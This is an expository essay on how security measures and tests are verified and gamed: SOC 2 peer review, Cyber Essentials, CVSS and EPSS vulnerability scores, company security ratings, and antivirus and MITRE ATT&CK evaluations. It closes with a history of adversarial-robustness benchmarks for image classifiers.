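No single body was clearly responsible for catching such a problem. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, points out that state boards govern individual accountants and that the Securities and Exchange Commission steps in when public companies are affected. He finds it less clear who is checking when private companies use the reports to win contracts.

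The AICPA's main tool is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. Enrolled firms must have one every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). SOC 2 is a small part of what reviewers see. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026), an analysis by the compliance company Secureframe, identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms in 24,041 peer review records.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how to review firms that do SOC 2 work in high volumes. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, one file often gives a reviewer too little evidence. A reviewer who finds unreasonably short timelines or other warning signs may select several engagements, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not respond to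 each client's risks, the work counts as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality management or submit finished work to an outside reviewer. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact review leaders before reviews of SOC 2 firms began.

Comparing five reports would be a good way to detect the kind of copying DeepDelver describes, but less useful against a firm that varied its wording and still did no testing. A peer reviewer reads the auditor's file and does not normally return to the client to test its controls, whereas the technical agencies in Gujarat went back and measured the pollution again. The reviewed firm also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the AICPA relies on the kind of payment that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

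In October the AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027. The changes Umesh describes would make reports easier to read and add points about AI, such as prompt manipulation and the management of training data, but they would not change who pays the auditor. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA also announced a partnership that month on a separate certificate for AI systems.

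### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The best case for a cheap certificate is Britain's Cyber Essentials, which the government launched in 2014 and requires for some of its contracts. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. A small company pays a few hundred pounds and answers a questionnaire, which a certification body checks. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on tests of the company's computers.

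The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance, even though the basic certificate costs careless companies little more than careful ones and so, by Spence's condition, should be a poor signal. The figure comes from insurance data, which is better evidence than a survey of satisfied customers because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk.

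The government's figure still comes from comparing companies that chose the certificate with companies that didn't. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that each year careful companies make 2 claims per 1,000 companies and careless ones make 30. If only careful companies get certified, and five in six of the uncertified companies are careless, the certified group will make 92% fewer claims per company. If one certified company in ten is careless, the difference falls to 81%. Self-selection alone could therefore produce the government's figure, but only with a very large gap between careful and careless companies and almost perfect sorting. It seems more likely that the controls prevent some claims and that self-selection exaggerates how many.

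The insurance may also distort the comparison. Smaller British organisations that certify their whole business can receive a basic policy with the certificate. A company that never sought insurance may forget it has a policy and so not claim after an attack.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The government could offer free certification to a random half of a few thousand small companies and insure all of them on the same terms. It could then compare insurance claims between the two halves, keeping companies that turned the offer down in the half that received it.

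## Vulnerability scores and company security ratings, 2005 to 2026

Many merchants must pass a quarterly scan under PCI DSS, and the result depends on a score that the scanner looks up for each flaw it finds. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), first published in 2005 and now owned by FIRST, an American non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. They are free to look up and easy to compare. They are also easier to test than most of the measures described so far, because people can observe attackers exploiting a particular flaw, and researchers can then check whether attackers favour flaws with high scores.

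### How a flaw gets a score from 0 to 10

In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Five concern the attack: whether it works over the internet, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something such as open a file, and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

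Each answer has a fixed weight. If the damage stays within the flawed component, the calculation is

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

and the score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a server without an account or a user's help. The three damage weights (C, I and A) are 0.56 each, so the impact is 5.87. The attack weights are 0.85 for internet access, 0.77 for needing no special conditions, 0.85 for needing no account and 0.85 for needing no action by a user. They give an exploitability of 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to click on a link first, the last weight drops to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8.

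The US government's vulnerability database, the NVD, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical" (NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*). The scoring questions have 2,592 possible sets of answers but produce at most 101 different scores, which means many flaws receive the same score.

This calculation gives only the base score. CVSS also lets users adjust it for current threats, such as published attack code, and for how important the affected machine is to their organisation. FIRST warns in its *User Guide* for version 3.1 that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". It repeated the point in a section heading of the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) and introduced the label CVSS-B for scores that leave out the adjustments. An analyst can work out a base score once for everybody, but each organisation has to make the local adjustments itself.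 *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the base metrics are the only ones the US standards institute NIST distributes at scale.

### From severity score to repair deadline

PCI DSS uses the score as a pass mark, with a hard threshold for repairs at 4, according to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018). The US government required its agencies' configuration-checking tools to use a protocol whose guidance recommended prioritizing repairs by base score. Companies also set their own repair deadlines by score. One security control listed by Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, is to repair flaws scored from 7.0 to 8.9 within seven days.

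A threshold needs no judgement about a particular company, so a scanner can apply it and an assessor can check the result. An engineer who follows it is also less likely to be blamed after a break-in.

### Do attackers exploit the flaws with high scores?

In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested the score with the case-control method, which researchers had used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They started with flaws that attackers had exploited and compared them with similar flaws.

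A preprint of this work, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), reports that the NVD listed 49,599 vulnerabilities and that the security company Symantec had recorded attacks on 1,277. Repairing every vulnerability with a score of 6 or more would have fixed 79% of the exploited ones, but also 56% of the others.

In the raw counts, attackers had exploited about 8.7% of the flaws scored 9 or higher, compared with 1.3% of those below 6. Part of this difference may come from the kinds of software Symantec's customers used. Allodi and Massacci compared the exploited flaws with control samples chosen to resemble them and estimated that repairing by score alone would reduce risk by only about 3%. Considering both the score and whether attack code was public or for sale on the black market could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. Their data excluded attacks aimed at one particular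 company, so the results mainly concern mass attacks.

### A score that estimates the chance of an attack

FIRST also hosts the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The first version, from 2019, used 16 facts about each flaw and could be calculated in a spreadsheet. The third version used 1,477, including the vendor, published attack code, mentions on Twitter and the answers used to calculate the CVSS score. Its machine-learning model was trained on attack attempts recorded by security companies' sensors around the world. The scores change daily, but anyone can download them, so using them takes little more work than using CVSS.

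Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, trained its third version on data up to October 2022 and compared its predictions with the attacks recorded in December. They report that repairing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean repairing 58.1% of all published vulnerabilities, including 82.1% of the exploited ones. Repairing everything with an EPSS probability of at least 0.088 would cover about as many exploited vulnerabilities but require repairing only 7.3% of all published ones. The table applies these rates to a company with 1,000 vulnerabilities, 50 of which attackers will exploit.

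| Rule | Repairs | Exploited flaws repaired | Exploited flaws missed | Repairs of flaws nobody exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 581 | 41 | 9 | 540 |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 73 | 41 | 9 | 32 |

Both rules cover 82% of the exploited flaws, but 93% of the repairs under the CVSS rule are wasted, compared with 44% under the EPSS rule. Attackers exploited about 4% of the vulnerabilities in the study, not the 5% assumed here, so the EPSS list would really be a little longer, at about 80. The CVSS rule is still better than random selection, since 581 repairs chosen at random would catch only 29 exploited flaws. Some of the repairs counted as wasted may also prove useful, because attackers may exploit those flaws after the 30 days.

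Few companies could make 581 repairs quickly. Research cited by Jacobs and colleagues found that companies fix about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. If the company can make 150 repairs, the study's rates imply that it would fix 17 exploited flaws by choosing the highest CVSS scores and 45 by choosing the highest EPSS scores. This comparison is rougher than the first because the two tests probably didn't cover exactly the same flaws. The published percentages imply that attackers exploited about 2.7% of the flaws in the CVSS test and 4% of those in the EPSS test.

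### What independent tests found

EPSS's developers test each version against later attacks. On the December 2022 data, the first three versions scored 0.30, 0.43 and 0.78, and CVSS scored 0.05, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The third version slowly became less accurate, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and a new model replaced it in March 2025. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, raised the score from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data. Those scores can't be compared with the 0.78 from 2022, because the data had changed. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in good results.

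In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) independently tested the fourth version. They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between 17 March and the end of 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days.

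CISA added 40 of the 38,368 vulnerabilities to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The EPSS list contained 16 of the 40 and the CVSS list contained 5, while a random list would have contained about 2. Of the 11 exploited vulnerabilities published in the first three months of 2026, the CVSS list contained 4 and the EPSS list contained 3, but these numbers are too small to show a difference between the lists. In both periods, more than half of the exploited vulnerabilities were on neither list.

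Ties were a large part of the problem for CVSS. Of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list, 1,678 went to flaws scored exactly 9.8, like the server flaw above. But 3,743 flaws had that score, so Martinuz and Ceravolo chose among them by publication date. Even the best possible choice would have raised the CVSS total only from 5 to 9.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) judged EPSS less favourably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They looked up earlier EPSS scores for all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in CISA's catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. They concluded that EPSS often fails to flag exploited vulnerabilities in advance.

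This is a severe test, because a cut-off of 0.5 will miss many flaws that a cut-off of 0.088 would catch. EPSS also scores only published flaws, and some flaws enter the catalogue almost as soon as they become public because attackers are already using them. In the same study, 12 of 13 exploited Microsoft flaws had high CVSS scores, but so did more than half of the 600 flaws in the sample. Still, the EPSS result is a good reason not to treat a low EPSS score as proof that a flaw can wait.

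### What EPSS leaves out

The sensors behind EPSS detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise. In the third version, they mostly monitored public-facing networks, so they were less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. EPSS also counts an attempt as exploitation even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Most exploited flaws affect few organisations. Half never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*.

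Someone might also be able to raise a flaw's EPSS score by generating tweets about it, because Jacobs and colleagues counted tweets without removing those posted by bots. Attackers could turn to low-scoring flaws if every defender used EPSS. Retraining should correct for this, but only after attackers have exploited some of those flaws.

Neither score shows how much harm an attack would do to a particular organisation. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) recommends how urgently to act based on exposure and the effects on the organisation's work (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026)). Koscinski and colleagues applied CISA's version to the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws. All 13 received the most urgent label if an attack would do great harm to the organisation's mission or the public, but none did if it would do little. It is sensible for the rating to depend on this,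 but it means a public database can't list a single SSVC rating for each flaw.

### Why CVSS thresholds persist

CVSS is still the default for deciding what to repair first, according to Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision*, more than a decade after Allodi and Massacci published their results. Anyone can test CVSS scores against later attacks, and several researchers have, but a poor result gives FIRST little reason to change the formula, because FIRST has never claimed that the base score predicts attacks. The organisations that set the thresholds do rely on the score to predict attacks, but others pay for most of the unnecessary repairs. Scanners, contracts and auditors all use the same score, so a company that drops it has to explain why to its auditors and the other parties to its contracts.

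EPSS's developers chose to predict something they could observe, so they could see when the third version was getting worse and check whether its replacement was better. Being able to test the model helped because they were also able and willing to change it.

But regular improvement makes EPSS harder to write into a rule. A base score usually stays the same for years, while an EPSS probability can change overnight. Empirical Security notes in its *EPSS* analysis of effort and coverage that the fourth version also changed how many repairs a given threshold requires. A company that had promised to fix every vulnerability scored above 0.1 could have a different amount of work after the update, even if its systems were the same.

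### Grading whole companies from the outside

Bitsight, a Boston company, grades organisations from signs visible on the internet. It can see how quickly an organisation updates its public servers, whether its web encryption is out of date, and whether computers at its internet addresses behave as if they had malware. It can't see whether the organisation has working backups or how far an intruder could get once inside its network. For example, an outside scan would not have shown that someone could reach Target's tills through a deli scale.

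The rated company doesn't have to cooperate, so a buyer can compare hundreds of suppliers without sending any of them a questionnaire. Marsh McLennan Agency says the ratings also help insurance underwriters develop cyber policies. The buyer or insurer relying on a rating can pay for it, which gives the rater less reason to be lenient. But rated companies still have a reason to work on what the rater can see. One of Bitsight's measures covers web headers, which are short instructions that a website sends to browsers. Adding them is useful, but much easier than finding a design flaw.

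A rater has to guess which internet addresses belong to a company, and can guess wrong. An infected laptop on a hotel's guest network may count against the hotel, and a company may lose points for servers it has sold. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for fair ratings, which called for a way to dispute and correct errors.

The main evidence for Bitsight's ratings comes from Marsh McLennan, which compared them with its own records of incidents and insurance claims from 2018 to 2021. The data covered 365,000 organisations, thousands of which had suffered an incident. Bitsight (2022) reported that its overall rating and 13 more specific measures correlated with incidents. It called the study independent because Marsh McLennan had chosen the method and done the analysis. But Bitsight supplied the ratings and promoted the results, and the two companies had announced a collaboration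 the year before. In that announcement, BitSight (2021) already advertised its rating as the only one "independently verified to correlate with data breach risk".

In a sample this large, a correlation can be statistically significant but of little use. Suppose that 1.1% of the worse-rated half of the organisations had an incident, compared with 0.9% of the better-rated half. Chance alone would almost never produce that gap, but an insurer would learn very little from it about any one customer. Larger companies may also have more visible flaws and more incidents because they have more computers. Some of Bitsight's measures, such as malware infections, can be signs of an attack that has already happened.

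Insurers can keep testing the ratings against their own claims data, but others have less data to work with. Martinuz and Ceravolo could download old EPSS scores and check them without permission, but Bitsight's data are proprietary, so a supplier that loses a contract over a low rating can't run a similar test.

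## Public tests of security products and how vendors respond, 2008 to 2026

Bitsight can rate a company without the company's help, but a laboratory needs working copies of security products to compare them. Vendors often influence whether the laboratory gets those copies, how it sets them up and who sees the results.

In a comparative test, the laboratory installs several products on identical computers and attacks each one in the same way. The results depend on the choice of attacks, because most products recognise last year's malware but fewer stop malware written last week. They also depend on the settings, since stricter ones block more attacks but also more legitimate programs. A good test includes harmless programs and counts false alarms, because a product that blocked everything would score 100% on malware alone.

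Many laboratories charge vendors for testing and for the right to use an award in advertisements. Like the Common Criteria laboratories, they risk losing a vendor's business if they give it a poor result. A vendor may also pay for a private test and keep an unflattering result to itself.

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives openly withholds the names of vendors that fall short. In September 2026, 11 of 14 business products earned its top certificate, but it did not name the other three (AV-Comparatives, *Toughest Test Yet*, 2026). For a separate test in May, it publicly listed only the nine products it had certified (AV-Comparatives, 2026). A buyer who can't find a product on such a list can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

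The September test had 50 attack scenarios and a pass mark of 92%. Suppose a product passed if it stopped at least 46 of the 50. A product that stops 90% of such attacks in the long run would then pass 43% of the time, and one that stops 95% would fail 10% of the time. A certificate from a test this small can't reliably separate nearly equal products.

### Lists of known malware

Earlier tests often used a fixed set of samples. From 1998 the British magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected everything on the WildList and raised no false alarms on clean files. The WildList was a list of viruses that researchers had confirmed were spreading. The award was easy to understand and advertise. But antivirus companies helped compile the list and could get the samples, so a pass mainly showed that a vendor kept its detection rules up to date.

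By the mid-2000s criminals were producing new variants too fast for any list of known malware to keep up. Vendors had also added features that judge a program by how it behaves when it runs, and tests that only scanned a folder of old files never triggered them. In 2008 vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on better methods. The vendors understood why the old tests had become misleading, but they were also helping to set the rules for testing their own products.

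### Special settings, licence terms and a lawsuit

In April 2015 AV-Comparatives, the German laboratory AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin announced that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had sent them a product that differed from the one most of its customers used. The test version used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. In Qihoo's main markets that engine was off by default and Qihoo's own was on, which the laboratories said gave users much less protection and more false alarms. They withdrew Qihoo's awards for the year. Qihoo rejected the accusation. Within days the laboratories also withdrew awards from Tencent, another Chinese company, over changes to its products that improved their results in speed tests but did little for users.

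A laboratory can avoid this problem by buying an ordinary copy, but the licence may forbid it to publish the results. Network Associates, the American vendor that owned McAfee, once barred customers from publishing reviews or test results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ruled against the restriction.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, went to court in 2017 to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its Falcon product. NSS, a Texas company that sold its research to corporate buyers, had earlier tested Falcon privately. CrowdStrike thought that test was flawed and declined to take part in a public one. NSS tested Falcon anyway, using a copy obtained through a reseller, and CrowdStrike said this broke its licence terms. A federal judge in Delaware refused to block publication, and NSS gave Falcon a poor rating.

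NSS later sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. In 2019 it settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew the 2017 result, and acknowledged that its test had been incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features had not been properly switched on. NSS dropped the rest of the case that year and closed in 2020, citing the pandemic. Its acknowledgment was part of a settlement, not an independent finding, so outsiders still can't tell how Falcon would have done with the right settings.

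### How the MITRE evaluations work

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started a different kind of test in 2018. It covers endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record what happens on each computer and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, each round begins when analysts choose a known group of attackers and study its methods. A second team writes tools that imitate those methods. MITRE then attacks a network it has built, with the vendor's product installed.

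MITRE breaks the attack into sub-steps, each matched to an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the detection test it lets the attack run and grades what the product reports at each sub-step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, list the grades used in 2022:

| Grade | What the product reports |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
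| Telemetry | A record of the action, but no alarm |
| General | An alarm, but not why or how the attacker acted |
| Tactic | An alarm that gives the attacker's purpose |
| Technique | An alarm that gives the purpose and the method |

A separate protection test shows whether, and how late, the product blocks the attack. MITRE publishes everything but adds "no scores, rankings, or ratings" (MITRE Engenuity, *ATT&CK Evaluations*).

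Vendors learn months ahead which attackers MITRE will imitate. A MITRE engineer says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that they don't know which of the listed techniques MITRE will use. Vendors can also adjust their products during the test. In 2024 they could use an optional fourth day to change the configuration and repeat steps, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, and MITRE marked the detections that needed a change.

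*Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals* (Chelmo, 2026) describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product that is tuned for the test and differs from the one customers install. Chelmo also alleges that in 2023 many vendors fed a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool into their products. He is a marketing director at Exabeam, which works with EDR vendors, and he doesn't name the vendors he accuses.

A good result therefore shows that a vendor can make its product detect a known attacker when the vendor knows in advance which one to expect. That ability is still useful, and *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, from Forrester, an analyst firm that advises buyers, describes it as the minimum for a security product.

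The test may also have made products better. Shen and colleagues found that AhnLab's product recorded 52% of sub-steps in the 2020 round and 76% in the 2022 round. But some of the apparent progress may come from the choice of attack, because MITRE imitated different attackers in each round, and two attacks can use the same technique in very different ways. In 2020 every product recorded the attackers archiving the data they had collected, while in 2022 only one of 30 did.

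### One set of results, several winners

MITRE declines to rank products, so vendors can choose their own measure. In this invented example, three products face an attack with five main steps and 20 sub-steps.

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps with at least one alarm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sub-steps recorded | **20** | 16 | 18 |
| Sub-steps with an alarm | 8 | 16 | **18** |
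| Alarms without a configuration change | 8 | **16** | 11 |
| False alarms | **0** | 3 | 9 |

Vendor A can claim the best visibility and the fewest false alarms, vendor B can claim the most detections without help, and vendor C can claim the most detections overall. All three can advertise that they detected 100% of the steps.

CrowdStrike similarly claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the 2020 round, but Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 sub-steps, of which its product missed 22. The product recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them. That leaves alarms for 64 sub-steps, or 37% of the total, though another figure in the same paper implies about 40%.

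Counting by steps makes a perfect score easy to reach. Suppose a product has a 37% chance of raising an alarm at each sub-step, and each step contains nine independent sub-steps. It would have a 73% chance of raising at least one alarm in every one of the 20 steps.

After MITRE Engenuity's 2023 round, at least five vendors advertised perfect scores. Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023) counted only detections made without delays or configuration changes. CrowdStrike (2023) announced 100% for protection, visibility and detection as an "industry-first". Cynet (2023) reported 100% visibility and alarm coverage and said this was "the first time" a vendor had achieved it. Both CrowdStrike and Cynet could claim a first because no vendor had achieved their results in an earlier round.

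SentinelOne's *Mitre Attack Evaluations* claimed 100% detection based on a count of 18 attack steps, although SentinelOne's product recorded only 96% of the sub-steps. Cybereason (2023) counted 19 steps in the same attack. It accused other vendors of cherry-picking and then listed its own "perfect results in nearly every aspect".

The press added its own rankings. eSecurity Planet's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations 2023* (2023) divided each product's detections by 143 sub-steps, or by 132 if the vendor had skipped the Linux tests. By that method, a product whose vendor skipped Linux would score 100% if it caught everything else, ahead of one that caught 140 of the full 143. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) condemned vendors' "mental gymnastics" but also called Cybereason's results the best in the evaluations' history and promoted the company's webinar.

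MITRE published detailed evidence without a simple comparison, so vendors supplied one. Buyers could in principle ignore the vendors' comparisons and read the published data, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says many security staff struggle to interpret the results.

### Why vendors left

| Round | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 |
| 2019 | 21 |
| 2020 | 29 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 29 |
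| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 11 |

The figures up to 2022 come from Shen and colleagues and the later ones from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025). Other counts for 2023 are 30 and 31.

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's MITRE round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to spend the resources on their products. SentinelOne (2025) cited "customer-focused initiatives". But ten of the lost participants had already gone by 2024. MITRE's lists show that three vendors joined in 2025 and 11 of the 19 from 2024 did not return, so the three well-known withdrawals were a minority of the departures even that year.

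The stated reason is plausible, since Chelmo says teams spend months preparing for the test. But in the statement announcing its withdrawal, Palo Alto Networks also advertised its results from two other laboratories. It was evidently still willing to spend time on testing, so the stated reason doesn't explain why this test was no longer worth the time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, as saying the evaluations had turned into "vendor theater", with companies investing heavily "for PR wins, not real security improvements". CrowdStrike took part that year. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told the magazine that his team tries to make each round harder and does not always "get the balance quite right". A yearly forum where vendors helped set the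 test's goals had also lapsed.

MITRE made the 2024 round harder by mixing in harmless activity and counting false alarms. Until then, a vendor could raise an alarm at everything without penalty. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* cites Forrester's finding that one participant generated more than a million alerts in three scenarios. Techzine writes that two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack.

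Palo Alto Networks left just after advertising 100% detection, so it lacked the obvious reason that vendors with poor results had. A vendor with a perfect score can only match it or do worse the next time, and matching it is worth less if rivals also claim 100%. Suppose preparation costs $1 million, a worse result costs $3 million in lost sales, and a perfect score is worth $5 million if no rival has one but only $500,000 if several do. A vendor with an 80% chance of a perfect score would then expect to gain $2.4 million in the first case and lose $1.2 million in the second.

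These numbers are invented, and no vendor has given this as its reason. Several vendors claimed 100% in 2023 and participation fell the next year, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that the test became harder. CrowdStrike may have been absent in 2024 because of the worldwide outage its software caused that July.

### Had the test stopped being informative?

Techzine offers another explanation for vendors leaving the test, which is that it no longer helps buyers compare products, so leaving would be no loss. The average detection score was 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, which Techzine considers a healthy spread. By 2025 the weaker vendors had left and the average was almost 100%.

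IT-Administrator, a German trade magazine, used MITRE's 2025 data to reach a very different result. It counted only alarms that received one of the two highest grades and needed no configuration change. By this count, three of the 11 products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps, with no false alarms. The median product detected 33 and the weakest 10. One product raised no qualifying alarms in the scenario built around cloud services and stolen identities, but detected 23 of 28 sub-steps in the other, which used more conventional malware.

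The counting rule probably explains most of the disagreement. Under the strict count, the test still distinguished products very well, and a company that relies on cloud services would have learned something important from it. But vendors advertised percentages that no longer distinguished their products. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several participants again highlighted 100% rates in particular categories. Techzine reported that Sophos claimed full coverage, but Forrester noted that Sophos had also blocked harmless activity in the false-alarm test.

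The 2025 results can't have caused the withdrawals, because MITRE published them in December, after the vendors had left. They do show that a demanding test can still produce useful evidence while losing its appeal to the companies it depends on. This differs from the fifth step of displacement, in which a cheaper measure draws customers away. Here, the vendors' own summaries of an expensive test may have made it less rewarding to take.

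### The 2026 round and a rival test

MITRE said it would revive the vendor forum for 2026, and in February it set up an advisory council to support the long-term future of ATT&CK and the evaluations. It has not yet published results for the 2026 Enterprise round. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian company that sells a monitoring service run by its own staff, announced in May that it would take part in that year's evaluations. MITRE has tested such services separately, so Field Effect may not be taking part in the Enterprise round.

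Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, all large vendors, have signed up for PIVOT, a new test run by the British laboratory SE Labs (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). SE Labs imitates known attackers' attacks from start to finish and records how far each one gets. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication.

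PIVOT will also include public rankings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026). This makes it unlikely that these vendors left or avoided MITRE simply because they feared comparison. A ranking sets the winner apart in a way that a shared 100% does not, but it also publicly places the other four lower. The results are due in January 2027, and the next round will show whether the lowest-ranked vendors are willing to return.

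## Robustness and safety benchmarks for machine learning, 2014 to 2026

MITRE could test a security product only if the vendor took part, but machine-learning researchers could often test models without permission because their colleagues published models that anyone could attack. By 2014 they knew that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give the wrong answer. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. As they began to invent defences, they needed a number to compare how well the defences worked.

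### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by a limited amount. A common limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. If f is the classifier, x the image (with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1), y the correct label and δ the attacker's change, the image counts as correct only if

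f(x + δ) = y for every δ in which no value exceeds 8/255.

This is hard to measure because it covers every version of an image that the attacker could make. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can set most of them to any of 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3,780 versions. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no version causes a mistake. For the rest, they run an attack program that searches for one. If the program finds one, the classifier has failed on that image, but if it finds none, the search may have missed one. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

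The limit on how much an attack may change an image made papers comparable. Results of 55% and 48% measure the same thing if both groups use the same images, the same limit and equally good attacks. But many real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop or mirror it, and someone who tampers with the training data doesn't need to change the picture at all.

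The limit may also let attackers change images too much. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. An attacker who knew about the detector would look for images that fool both the classifier and the detector, so testing the detector would require an adaptive attack, designed against that particular defence.

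### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many attack programs follow the gradient, a slope that shows which small change to an image would push the classifier towards a mistake. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding random noise, without removing the images that fool the classifier. The attack then fails to find those images, so the robust accuracy looks high.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcame each form of hiding. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected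 advice on testing and observed that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect.

Inventors of defences then began to run adaptive attacks themselves, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from three leading conferences, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on all of them. Tramèr's team chose the thirteen to illustrate a variety of strategies, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field. The seven out of nine from 2018 come closer to one. Inventors also have an incentive not to find a successful attack on their own defence, since it may keep their paper from being published.

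Earlier work had described five signs that often appear when a defence hides its gradient, and it became a common shortcut to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still be broken by an attack designed for it.

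### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, a free program released in 2020, replaced attacks chosen by a classifier's inventor with a standard set. Some of these attacks use the model's internals, and others use only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, so adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and its inventor's attack fools it on 250 of those. The inventor reports a score of 60%. If AutoAttack fools it on the same 250 and 150 more, the score falls to 45%.

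*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, and the leaderboard now covers more than 120 models. The paper cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave a lower, and therefore better, estimate of robustness than the original publication for almost every defence.

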